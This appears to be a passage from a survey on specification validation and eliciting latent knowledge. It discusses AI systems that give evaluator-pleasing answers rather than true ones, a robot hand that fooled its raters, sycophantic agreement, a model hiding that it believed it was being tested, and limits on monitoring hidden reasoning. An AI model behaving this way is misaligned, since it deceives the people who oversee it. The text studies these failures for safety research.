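These figures depend on the accuracy of their labels, most of which came from another AI system, GPT-6 Astra. A person reviewed a case only if Astra's label was uncertain or conflicted with the project's history. The check against history is useful because a statement that developers later repaired was probably unfaithful before the repair. But where there was no repair to compare with, a confident mistake by Astra counted as the correct answer. GPT-6.1 Sol comes from the same company and may well make some of the same mistakes, in which case its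 score partly measures how far the two models agree.

A benchmark with human labels gives a similar figure. In *REFORM* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), experts labeled 859 formal statements, and the best model matched their labels 85.8% of the time. The two results aren't directly comparable, because those statements weren't part of a larger project and the models were a year older. Still, their similarity makes it less likely that Astra's labels have inflated the newer figure by very much.

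A model can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. One Lean statement in LeanReviewBench omitted its source's assumption that every number in the system has a negative. GPT-6.1 Sol correctly labeled the statement unfaithful, but wrote that this difference didn't matter because any finite system of this kind allows subtraction. That is false for a system with only 0 and 1 in which addition means "or" and multiplication means "and". There, 1 plus anything is 1, so 1 has no negative. Someone who relied on the model's explanation would not have corrected the omission.

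### Checking database queries

Tests of database querying usually run the generated query and the answer key's query on one database and compare the results. *SPOTIT* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) instead has a solver search for a small database on which the two queries differ. The search allowed at most five rows per table, and finding a difference usually took a few seconds.

One question in the BIRD collection is about the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein. The key excludes normal results with this condition:

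```
WHERE T2.rnp != '-' OR '+-'
```

The annotator evidently wanted to exclude both "-" and "+-". But the database treats the second half as a separate condition that is always false, so the query excludes only "-". On BIRD's database, this query and a correct one return the same date of birth, so the usual test does not detect the error.

Klopfenstein and colleagues applied the search to ten systems on 1,533 questions. The leading system's score fell from 71.3% to 58.8%, which moved it from first place to third. The solver can prove that two queries differ, but it cannot determine which one answers the question. When the researchers examined 50 of the leading system's queries that differed from the key, they found that the generated query was wrong in 26% of them and the question was ambiguous in 10%. In most of the others, the key was wrong.

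*ROSE* (Pei, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tries to judge directly whether a generated query answers the question. When the query returns a different result from the answer key, one model makes that judgement without seeing the key. If it approves the query, a second model uses the key as evidence against that verdict, and may conclude that the query is wrong, that the key is wrong or that both are reasonable readings. The verdicts' agreement with human experts scored 80.4, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement. Comparing results with the key alone scored 25.6. Without the second model the score fell to 60.7, so consulting the key helped even though it was unreliable.

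By this measure GPT-5 answered 88.9% of a sample of BIRD questions correctly, compared with 55.7% by the usual comparison. Pei and colleagues raised GPT-5's score by not counting every difference from the key as an error, whereas Klopfenstein and colleagues lowered their systems' scores by doing so. The method's agreement with experts probably overstates its accuracy, because Pei and colleagues kept only the 585 queries on which two experts gave the same verdict. This removed many cases where it was unclear what the asker wanted.

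### Does agreement show what the asker meant?

Most of these methods treat agreement as evidence. Two people who make mistakes independently will seldom make the same one, so if they reach the same formula, the most likely explanation is that both understood the request. A result from Klopfenstein and colleagues supports this. On 36 questions, all ten systems passed the ordinary test, but the search could distinguish their queries from the key. The key was faulty in 31 of these, the question was ambiguous in three, and the systems were wrong in two.

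The argument requires the formalizations to be independent, and Maji (2026), in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, shows that they can easily agree because they share a source. One model turned the numerical entry criteria of a clinical trial into a logical condition, another wrote a program to apply the criteria, and Dafny checked whether the two matched. When both models worked from the same prepared list of facts, the condition and the program matched at the first attempt in 50 of 52 documents. When each model worked from the original text instead, the match rate was 59.3% with one model in both roles and 34.4% with the most capable pair.

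Some of that disagreement may not be error. Maji told the first model to follow the wording exactly and the second to infer what the clinicians intended, including limits that the text only implied. Both models could have followed their instructions and still produced different criteria. Without reference answers, the match rate can't show which criteria the clinicians would have accepted.

Separate formalizations of a request must all start from the same text, and the models that write them have learned how people usually use words from much the same writing. Their agreement is therefore good evidence of what a request normally means. If nine in ten people who say "remove duplicates" want one copy of each number, a unanimous vote for that reading will serve those nine well. The tenth, who wants [1,3,4], gets the same result, and neither formalizing the request in a second language nor translating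 the specification back into English will reveal that she meant something else.

Disagreement between specifications can be more useful to the user, because it shows what to ask about. HumanEval/154, the exercise about rotated words, leaves the answer for the empty word undecided. In one of the two languages Dai and colleagues used, eight of ten specifications required "no" for the empty word, while all ten in the other required "yes". Dai and colleagues conclude that such a conflict identifies a decision for the user to make. But someone who had worked only in the second language would have seen ten identical answers and had no reason to ask.

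Agreement is therefore much better evidence that a specification matches the ordinary meaning of the words in their setting, as the question-and-context view requires, than that it matches what the asker intended, as the intention view requires. The checks are worth running because the two standards usually coincide. They differ when the asker wants something unusual or has left something out, as Erdős may have done in the 1997 wording of problem 124.

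## Whether people can tell what a specification says

If the automatic checks don't catch a mismatch between a specification and what the user meant, nobody will find it unless she does. On the intention view, she is the final judge of her specification, so the view depends on her being able to recognise a wrong one.

### Will the robot always win?

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) of MIT Lincoln Laboratory tested whether people can tell what a specification means when it is written in temporal logic, which has symbols for "always" and "at some time". They found 25 papers claiming that people can interpret such specifications, but none had tested this on anyone except its own authors.

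In their experiment, 62 adults saw positions from a game of capture the flag, played on a grid. The blue side wins by reaching a flag and bringing it home while avoiding any red robots, which stay where they are. Each position came with rules for blue's movements, and participants had to decide whether blue would always win by following them. Here is an invented set of rules of this kind, where F means "at some moment in this interval" and G means "at every moment in it":

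```
F[0,20] (at the flag)  and  F[0,30] (at home)  and  G[0,30] (not on a red square)
```

It's easy to picture a robot that fetches the flag and carries it home. But a robot that starts at home meets the second condition at moment 0, so it can walk to the flag and stay there. The rules are too loose. The repair is to put the second condition inside the first, so that the robot has to get home after reaching the flag:

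```
F[0,20] (at the flag  and  F[0,10] (at home))  and  G[0,30] (not on a red square)
```

Participants could answer that blue always wins, that no plan can satisfy the rules, or that some plan satisfies them and loses. Each person judged 30 cases and earned extra money for right answers. On average they got 13.6 right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would average 33%. But "blue always wins" was the right answer for half of the specifications, so a person who gave it every time would have averaged about 50%, which is higher than the participants' average.

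Participants more often than not judged valid specifications correctly but misjudged those that let blue lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people stop once they find one winning plan, although the question is whether every plan the specification allows wins. If so, readers are weakest at spotting specifications that are too loose.

Participants saw a raw formula, indented English or a decision tree, and the format varied from case to case. They preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. Unfamiliar symbols therefore can't have been the main problem, and a readable notation, like the formal query language that Councilman and colleagues designed, may not be enough by itself.

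Participants who were more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28). The 13 participants familiar with these methods were also very confident, about equally so whether they were right or wrong. The rule sets were no longer than a paragraph, which Siu told MIT News (2023) was "much shorter than anything you'd encounter in any real system".

The experiment tested more than reading, because a participant could understand every rule and still overlook a route that the rules allowed. Even the experts probably had little practice at checking specifications by hand. But an asker who wants a guarantee has to do the same work. She wants to win, and the rules are about squares and moments, so she has to work out whether they ensure a win.

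Trained readers do better on narrower questions. Siu and colleagues cite a study of students on a specification course, who recognised the symbols of a language called Z 89% of the time but interpreted logical implications correctly only 79% of the time. In another study, people who knew temporal logic judged whether a single run satisfied a formula, and they too did better than the capture-the-flag players. They had only two answers to choose from, which helps, and only one run to consider.

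### Judging one case at a time

TiCoder, which asks users about test cases, relies on single cases being easier to judge. Lahiri describes the exchange in which the user rejected [2,2]. She types "Find the shared elements from two lists", and a language model writes several candidate programs and, separately, several tests. TiCoder asks whether [1,2,3] and [2,3,4] should give [2,3]. She says yes, and TiCoder discards any program that returns something else. Then it asks whether [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] should give [2,2]. She says no, so it discards the programs that keep repeats. TiCoder shows her the remaining programs and keeps the test she approved with the code to check later changes.

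To choose its questions, TiCoder runs every test on every candidate program and scores the test by how evenly it splits them:

score = min(programs that pass, programs that fail) / max(programs that pass, programs that fail)

Suppose all ten candidates return [2,3] in the first test. The score is 0/10 = 0, because the user's answer couldn't help TiCoder choose between them. If four return [2,2] in the second test and six don't, the score is 4/6, or about 0.67, and either answer removes at least four programs. TiCoder would therefore ask about the repeats first.

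The rule can only find differences among the candidate programs. If all ten return [2], a test that proposes [2,2] scores 0, and a user who wanted [2,2] may never learn that there was a choice. Voting has the same weakness, since the candidates all come from one model's interpretation of the request. The rule also ignores programs that crash. In one exercise, the top-scoring test used an empty list, on which 8 programs passed, 11 failed and 61 crashed. The correct reply was "undefined", which removed none of the programs.

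Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, tried the method on 15 programmers. Each did three tasks with three different assistants. One simply showed five programs, four of which had bugs that GPT-3.5 had produced. Another first had the programmer judge two tests, and the third gave the test inputs and had the programmer supply the outputs. The programmer then had to pick the correct program or decide that none was correct.

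| Assistant | Correct | Reported mental load (0–100) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows five programs | 40% | 45 | 328 seconds |
| Asks the user to judge tests | 84% | 28 | 284 seconds |
| Asks the user to supply outputs | 64% | 30 | 254 seconds |

The rise from 40% to 84% is statistically significant. The rise to 64% isn't, and neither are the differences in time.

One task shows why judging a test was easier than completing it. The program had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0, so for [1,2,4,6] the answer is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed answer accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues acknowledge that people might also have accepted 3 if the assistant had proposed it. Approving that wrong test would have made TiCoder discard every correct program. But in another task, where the program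 had to recognise two lowercase words joined by an underscore, everyone asked to judge a wrong test rejected it. That test counted "Hello_world" as a match.

The experiment had only 15 participants, and each used each assistant once, so one person counts for nearly seven percentage points. Lahiri describes them as professional developers, but nine came from academia. Some of the gain would also have appeared if participants had chosen at random, because correct answers to the tests left three or four programs to choose from instead of five.

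More important for the intention view, the researchers chose the tasks and explained what each program should do, so participants were comparing examples with a written description of somebody else's intention. The result is good evidence that people can tell whether an example fits a purpose they understand, but not much evidence about askers who haven't decided what they want.

Fakhoury and colleagues also ran the method on whole benchmarks, with a correct program answering in place of the user. On HumanEval, a version of GPT-4 got 61% of the exercises right at its first attempt. One yes-or-no question raised this to 76%, and five raised it to 79%. A real user makes mistakes, so the 76% and 79% are upper limits, but they suggest that most of the improvement comes from the first well-chosen question.

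The 45% and the 84% come from different people doing different tasks, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much better examples are than formulas. Examples are still likely to be easier, because a person judging [2,2] has one result to consider, while a person judging a rule has to consider everything it permits. But approving [2,2] covers only that one result. Siu and colleagues recommend showing people example runs alongside the specification, which seems the best use of both. With the invented rules above, one run in which the robot walked to the flag and stopped would have exposed the fault.

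### How much there is to read

A few examples aren't enough to approve a theorem about all numbers or all random paths. To know what a Lean theorem means, a person has to read its statement, the definitions the statement uses, and the definitions those use. In one Lean project on Brownian motion, the mathematical model of a randomly jittering particle, the main theorem depends on 227 of the project's definitions and theorems. *Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) presents a tool, Lean Compass, that reduces the list to 14.

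Lean Compass relies on every item in Lean having a type and a value. A theorem's type is its statement, and its value is its proof. A definition's type gives the kind of thing it defines, such as a function from numbers to numbers, and its value specifies which function. The tool starts from the main theorem and follows every reference from item to item, except those that occur only in a theorem's proof.

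Leaving these out is safe because the kernel has checked the proof, and even a lemma in the proof that states something odd can't change what the main theorem states. The tool keeps the values of definitions because they can change the theorem's meaning, and it keeps every axiom because Lean accepts axioms without proof.

| Theorem | Items before pruning | Items after |
|---|---|---|
| Carleson's theorem on Fourier series | 1,963 | 5 |
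| A form of the prime number theorem | 309 | 1 |
| Main theorem on Brownian motion | 227 | 14 |
| Wick's theorem, from quantum field theory | 196 | 94 |
| A result about digital signatures | 9 | 8 |

The tool helps most when a short statement has a long proof, and much less with the digital signatures, where most of the items are definitions the reader needs.

Yanahama and Sannai counted items and didn't measure how long people took to read them or how many faults they found. A single item can be enough to mislead. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe a test in which an AI system had to translate a deliberately wrong step: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right value is 9 × 5 = 45. The system wrote:

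```
theorem step (x : ℕ) (h : 3^x = 5) : 3^(x+2) = 51
```

The symbol ℕ makes x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the condition is impossible and Lean will accept a proof of the false conclusion. The statement has no unnecessary parts, but a reader still has to notice the ℕ to see the problem.

Lean Compass also treats Lean's mathematical library as trusted and leaves it off the list. That is reasonable, since many experts have reviewed the library, but a sound definition may still not be the one the reader expects. Whole-number subtraction that stops at zero is in the library, so the tool wouldn't have flagged it in the problem about the sets M and N. Projects also have to choose their own definitions, and *Formalization of Brownian motion in Lean* (2025) notes that there are always several ways to turn a mathematical concept into a Lean definition. Qiu and colleagues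 warn that a definition with a suitable name may leave out an important requirement, and a reader inclined to approve may not check the definition itself.

### Reading the word "proved"

Most people who rely on a proof will see only a sentence about it. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), for example, announces that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic did the work with the company Theorem.

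The specifications came from existing fuzz tests, which are small programs that feed a library huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), software converted these tests into specifications, and the proofs came to about 180 million lines. Nobody has to read the proofs, for the same reason that Lean Compass can skip them, but a user does need to know exactly what was proved. The claim is that each single-threaded test program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, in a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Most of these details come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

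| Part of the claim | What a user learns | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| "exits normally" | The program doesn't crash, misuse memory or fail its own assertions | Whether the output is right, unless an assertion checks it |
| "every input under 64 MB" | There are no exceptions, even among inputs that nobody has tried | Larger inputs |
| "test program" | The library is safe when a program calls it as the test does | Functions that the test never calls, and other ways of calling the library |
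| "single-threaded" | The program is safe when it does one thing at a time | Programs that run several threads at once |
| "a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux" | The compiled instructions are safe, so the user needn't trust the compiler | Other processors, and any difference between the model and a real machine |

A decompression library could meet this specification even if it always returned an empty file, so the specification requires much less than users want. But the specification is easy to validate, because almost every user wants a program not to crash. A user who knows how little the specification requires can rely on it more safely than on an ambitious one that she has misread.

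She also has to check that the claim is about her copy. OpenNET reports that Claude found hundreds of bugs and prepared fixes, and where a library needed a fix, the proof is about the repaired version. Her computer may well have an x86 processor, which uses different compiled instructions. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) writes that x86 is notably harder to model than RISC-V but much more widely used, and announces a proof that covers one x86 program running on Linux from start to finish.

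Proofs about source code leave more of the system beneath the code unverified. Ten AI agents wrote a version of the compression library zlib in Lean and proved it correct. *log who watches the watchers* reports that fuzzing this version exposed a buffer overflow, a serious memory error, in the Lean runtime, which Lean programs need to run. The proof didn't cover the runtime, so the overflow doesn't make it wrong.

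A proof can also be about a description that doesn't match the actual program. Tolmach and Klaus report that when researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a widely used data store, it essentially reproduced the appendix of the academic paper behind Etcd's algorithm. The formal model passed every check on its form but had little to do with Etcd's code. Anthropic's proofs avoid this particular risk because they are about the compiled instructions.

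In the same project, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for zlib's data format. This tells a user much more than a proof that a program won't crash, because the standard determines which outputs are right. But RFC 1950 is written in prose, and someone had to turn it into formulas before Claude could start the proof. Both results count as formal verification, but Keles (2026) points out in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people use this term for many different things. To rely on either result, a user needs to know the limits of the claim, and for the zlib proof she also needs to trust someone's reading of the standard.

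## When the system describes the world in different concepts from the asker's

An AI system that learns about the world from raw data may form its own concepts, and its conclusions then need translating into the asker's concepts before they can answer her question. This problem doesn't arise when someone turns RFC 1950 into formulas. They may misread the prose, but the prose and the formulas are about the same bytes. A shop and its database likewise share a vocabulary of customers and orders.

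In 2021 the AI researcher Paul Christiano described this translation with a small formal model. The model led to a problem that researchers call eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to train an AI system to report what it knows about things that people can't check.

### Two world models and a map

A person's world model, in Christiano's setup, starts with a set S of possible states, each of which is a whole course of events. P gives the probability of each state. Ω is the set of things she might observe, such as videos, and the function O gives the observation that each state would produce. Another function, Answer, takes a question and a set of beliefs about S and returns an answer. When she observes ω, an ideally careful person updates her beliefs and then applies Answer to them:

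HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

The AI system receives the same observations but has its own states S′, probabilities P′ and observation function O′. It might describe a room as a cloud of small moving parts instead of a few solid objects, or classify plants in a way that has no category for trees. To count the trees in a garden, it needs a map c from its own states to the person's:

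IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

The system reaches its conclusions in its own concepts, c translates them into the asker's, and Answer puts the result into words. Theories of questions, such as Groenendijk and Stokhof's, describe what Answer does, but they start from a single set of possible worlds and so don't need c.

### A cat on a video

Suppose someone asks whether there is a cat in a room, and the only evidence is a video that shows one. The asker's world model has three states.

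| State | Probability before the video | Would the video show a cat? | Probability after the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat, genuine video | 0.5 | yes | 0.9998 |
| No cat, genuine video | 0.4999 | no | 0 |
| No cat, faked video | 0.0001 | yes | 0.0002 |

The video rules out the middle state, so the probability of a cat is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.0001), or about 99.98%.

The AI system starts with the same odds, 5,000 to 1 in favour of a real cat. But in the system's model, faint irregularities in the file are 45,000 times as likely in a faked video as in a genuine one. The odds become 5,000 to 45,000, or 1 to 9, so the system's probability for a cat is 10%. In the human model, these irregularities are noise, equally likely in faked and genuine videos, so the probability for a cat stays at 99.98%.

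The asker knows what a faked video is, so c can express the system's conclusion in her terms. Because she asked about the cat, not the video, 10% is the answer she wanted. But she would reject it if she could compare it only with the video. This complicates defining the intended set as the pairs the asker *would* accept, because what she accepts depends on what she has seen. The definition has to mean the pairs she would accept if she knew the relevant facts, which in this case only the system knows.

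### Why training may favour the wrong answer

Developers often train a system by having people check its answers. People who see only the video will mark "10%" as a mistake, so the training will reward the human's answer. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a similar problem in a 2017 experiment. A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, and people judged it from a video. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but it looked like a grasp, so the people approved.

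Keeping faked videos out of the training data doesn't solve the problem. The two kinds of answer nearly always agree on genuine videos, so even perfect feedback can't distinguish them, much as a test on small numbers can't distinguish addition from quaddition. Which one the system learns may then depend on which is simpler to represent.

Christiano feared that the system would give the human's answer, by predicting the video with its own world model and then working out what a person would infer from it. This requires both world models but not c, which could be very complicated. But c and the system's own model together already determine most of the human model, so this method is simpler only if c takes more information to specify than the human model does. Christiano thought it might. People plausibly arrive at their world models by looking for simple ones that predict what they observe,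 so a training process that favours simplicity should find the human model easily. There is no similar reason to expect it to find c. Christiano wasn't confident in this argument, and it's hard to settle without a pair of world models to compare.

One possible remedy is to require that neighbouring states in the system's model have neighbouring translations. The intended map would meet this requirement, but the human's answer can jump between similar states. For example, a human would take a perfect forgery for a real cat, but would answer "faked" if the edge of the fake showed in one frame. However, Christiano couldn't find a way to learn which of the system's states are neighbours.

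AI helpers could also gather so many kinds of evidence that imitating a person's interpretation of it all becomes harder than learning c. Christiano expected this to help only modestly unless the sensors were impossible to fool, since a system could probably find a shortcut that ignored most of the detail.

### What the map leaves out

The cat example is easy in one respect, because the human model includes faked videos. Suppose instead that the system's model includes bacteria and the human's doesn't. Then c discards everything the system knows about bacteria, and Alice's illness looks like bad luck to the human. In Christiano's more extreme example, an AI system's plan involves machines so small that people have no concept of them. After translation, people appear to be in control of events, although the machines could easily overpower them.

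Christiano at first expected this loss of information to be a severe problem, but came to think it was probably tolerable. People care about events they can't understand only if those events have consequences they can understand. Suppose the tiny machines slightly bias seemingly random processes in people's brains so that people choose to make more paperclips. People could ask whether these processes consistently favour paperclips without having a concept of the machines, and a system that knew the answer could give it in ordinary words. People who are safe and have time to think can also learn the missing concepts later and judge for themselves. Christiano assumed for this argument that people's abilities otherwise matched the AI's, and he was still not certain of his conclusion.

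The argument supports the claim that people could protect themselves more strongly than the claim that any particular answer is right. For that protection, someone has to ask about the paperclips. A person who asks only whether people are in control will get "yes", for the same reason that a query about a cancelled exam returns "none".

The map also has to give a definite result where the concepts don't match. If Alice has unusual bacteria in her lungs that will never make her ill, c must count her as sick or not sick. Christiano thought it would be better for the system to explain the complication, though not necessary for safety. Most askers have never decided whether "sick" covers such a case, so neither "yes" nor "no" would reflect an intention they already had.

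### The impossibility theorem

A system may learn to give the human's answer even when the two share every concept. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a result about this danger in such a setting in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Each aspect of the environment is a variable with a unique name. A question names a variable, and an answer gives its value. This removes nearly everything that makes questions hard to interpret, including presuppositions and the asker's purpose, so any remaining difficulty is about honesty.

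They call an answer truthful if it gives the variable's real value, and honest if it gives the value the system considers most probable. In the cat example the honest answer is "no cat", since the system puts the probability of a cat at only 10%. In one of their own examples, a football referee relies on linesmen, who are right 99% of the time, to tell him whether a player is offside. If he repeats one of their mistakes, he is honest but not truthful. Another referee has linesmen who are always right, but he wrongly believes they have taken bribes and overrules them, so he is also honest but not truthful.

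A system with enough capability and information will make neither kind of mistake. Under some technical conditions, its honest answers are then exactly the truthful ones. This suggests the simple plan of rewarding true answers in training and expecting an honest system to result.

The theorem shows what can go wrong with this plan. Friedl and colleagues illustrate their setting with a system that receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and answers questions about the weather. Suppose the developers see the same measurements and reward any answer that matches their own best guess. While the instruments work, their guesses about the wind are right, so two different goals earn full marks:

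- to give the most probable value of the wind
- to give the value that the developers would give

After training, the wind gauge jams and shows "no wind" every day. The system learns of the fault, but the developers don't. A system with the first goal ignores the gauge and estimates the wind from the temperature and rainfall, while one with the second goal answers "no wind". Friedl and colleagues call the second system an evaluation simulator.

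The general proof has the same form. It compares a reward for giving the most probable value with a reward for agreeing with the evaluator. If the evaluator never errs in training, the same behaviour is optimal under both rewards there, but the optimal behaviours differ wherever the evaluator errs outside training. A training strategy that does not favour any of the systems that do equally well in training may therefore produce the evaluation simulator. If the evaluator also makes predictable mistakes during training, every system that performs optimally is dishonest.

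The theorem depends heavily on the meaning of "indifferent". Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two systems if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. The theorem therefore wouldn't apply if developers had good grounds to think that training favours honest systems. It rules out a guarantee of honesty from feedback alone, but gives no probability that a system will turn out dishonest. Christiano's argument about simplicity gives some reason to think that training favours dishonest systems and, if it is right, makes this failure likely as well as possible.

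Because the system and the developers share all their variables, c plays no role in this setting. The theorem therefore doesn't show how much harder the problem becomes when their concepts differ. Friedl and colleagues leave open what would count as an honest answer if the question's variable corresponded to nothing in the system's world model.

### Describing the evaluator

Training that depends only on behaviour can still give a system extra information, such as a description of its evaluator. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026), a language model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct. The reward sometimes favoured agreeing with wrong answers. Each prompt stated how easily the evaluator could be swayed, and the reward for agreeing was higher when the evaluator was easier to sway. When told after training that the evaluator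 couldn't be swayed at all, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without these descriptions.

The approach is attractive because even an evaluation simulator gives the right answer if the evaluator it simulates is never wrong. Six of the nine training runs produced the improvement, but the other three failed to overcome the original model's tendency to agree. "Correct" also had the same meaning for the model and the researchers in this task. A model that simulated a perfect evaluator would still need to interpret "sick" as that evaluator did to answer a question about Alice's harmless bacteria.

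### Reading a model's internal states

If feedback on behaviour can't guarantee honest answers, developers might look for the 10% inside the system instead. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives a practical reason to try. Developers now catch many problems by reading a model's outputs and written reasoning, but in future more of a model's thinking may not appear in either. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey's team at Anthropic therefore wants to improve monitoring of a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes between input and output.

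A list of numbers also needs translating, so this approach requires finding at least part of c. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains two copies of the model under study. One learns to describe an activation in English, and the other learns to recover the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the recovered numbers are close to the originals. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions showed cases where the model believed it was being tested but hadn't said so, and the researchers supported these findings with other methods.

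As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge, this training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions. If the describing copy always wrote "dog" for a cat, the other copy could learn to turn "dog" back into the numbers for a cat, and their score would be no worse. Translating a formula into English and back has the same weakness. A private code this crude is unlikely, because both copies start out using English in the ordinary way. Better evidence comes from descriptions that people can check, such as a user's occupation when the conversation reveals it. But people can check only what they can find out in some other way, and the method would be most valuable for what they can't.

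Other methods use a simpler translation, a linear map, which can only add up features with fixed weights. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of an existing tool that applies one linear map to the activations at each layer of a model to read out the concepts represented there. Lang and Forré worked out when a linear translation is good enough for interpreting human feedback. They represent a person's judgement as a sum of features, such as how firmly she believes a robot hand is grasping a ball, each weighted by how much she values it. If the system's features translate linearly into hers, in a way that fits what she believes when she watches the video, then a model built on the system's features can represent any judgement she could make. Under further conditions, developers could use that model to work out what she values even when she is wrong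 about what happened. They would then count her approval of the hovering hand as evidence that she values grasping, which is what she thought she saw.

But many human concepts aren't weighted sums of the system's features. Suppose the system has a separate feature for contact with each of two fingers, and grasping requires both. A weighted sum that gives 1 for both fingers and 0 for neither must give 0.5 or more for at least one finger alone. The translation works only if the system also has a feature for the two fingers together, and a system isn't guaranteed to have features that fit the asker's concepts this well.

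### What a query means to Scientist AI

Friedl and colleagues write that their results also apply to Scientist AI, a design from Yoshua Bengio's group for a system that estimates probabilities and has no goals of its own. The design tries to build the difference between the two kinds of answer into the query. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), the system answers a query (x, y) by estimating how probable y is if x is true. Both x and y are built from statements, and every statement that is definitely true or false names a variable, which equals 1 if the statement is true. For example, "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" names a variable, but "Hello!" doesn't.

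The training data distinguish what people say from what is true. "The guard reported that there was a cat in the room" and "There was a cat in the room" refer to different variables. The human's answer would be a good reply if the question were what the guard would report, but the intended answer is the right one when the question is about the cat. Most of the data are reports. To explain a report, the system must account for whether the reported claim is true, so training also adjusts the probability of the claim itself.

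These definitions stipulate what each query means, but they don't ensure that a trained system will use the sentence about the cat as people do. Bengio and colleagues concede that skill with language doesn't guarantee that such a variable "has the intended denotation", but they assume it will, given enough data and computation. Their main reason is that the variable has to fit with paraphrases, translations, measurements and everything that follows from the statement or contradicts it. A private meaning might fit some of these, but it should need extra complexity to fit them all.

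An example shows how this could work. Suppose a cat in the room would empty its food bowl with probability 0.8, and without a cat the bowl ends up empty with probability 0.1. If the probability of a cat is 10%, then the probability of an empty bowl is:

0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17

If "there is a cat" had come to mean "people who watch the video would conclude that there is a cat", the system would assign a probability of nearly 100% to the cat and still 17% to the empty bowl. A tester who knew how cats eat would notice that something was wrong.

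The system's probabilities would still agree with one another. The sum above uses the law of total probability, and *Latent Coherence* (2026) examines whether current language models' probabilities already obey it. Scientist AI's training would penalize violations. But a system can obey the law while using a sentence in a sense that nobody intended. If the system also took "the bowl is empty" to mean what viewers would conclude, the tester's two questions wouldn't reveal the misinterpretation, and someone would have to look at the bowl. Direct measurements in the training data are therefore important to the proposal.

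Friedl and colleagues' theorem may not cover this design, although they suggest it does. The theorem concerns training that rewards agreement with an evaluator, whereas Scientist AI's training has a single correct target for each query, the probability that follows from its data and its prior (the probabilities it starts with). But the prior can still make an unintended meaning the target. If the prior treats it as simpler for "there is a cat" to depend on what people believe than on where the cat is, the human's answer becomes the target, and perfect training will produce it. Bengio and colleagues expect private meanings to be more complicated than the intended one, while Christiano feared the reverse. Neither has shown which is true, and the answer may differ from one subject to another. Bengio and colleagues propose tests for any system that someone builds, such as whether it treats translations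 of a statement alike and distinguishes "x" from "someone said x".

Bengio and colleagues also want the system to allow for ambiguity. If a statement has several readings, the system shouldn't confidently exclude the one the asker intended, so the probability it returns includes uncertainty about the statement's meaning. This is safer than a confident misreading, but the result can be hard to interpret. A probability of 50% for "Alice is sick" could reflect uncertainty about what is in her lungs, or only about whether her condition counts as sick. The design lets the asker request the statements the system used to reach its estimate. These would help only if the relevant information can be put into words, and Bengio and colleagues accept that some of the system's internal representations may not be expressible as statements.
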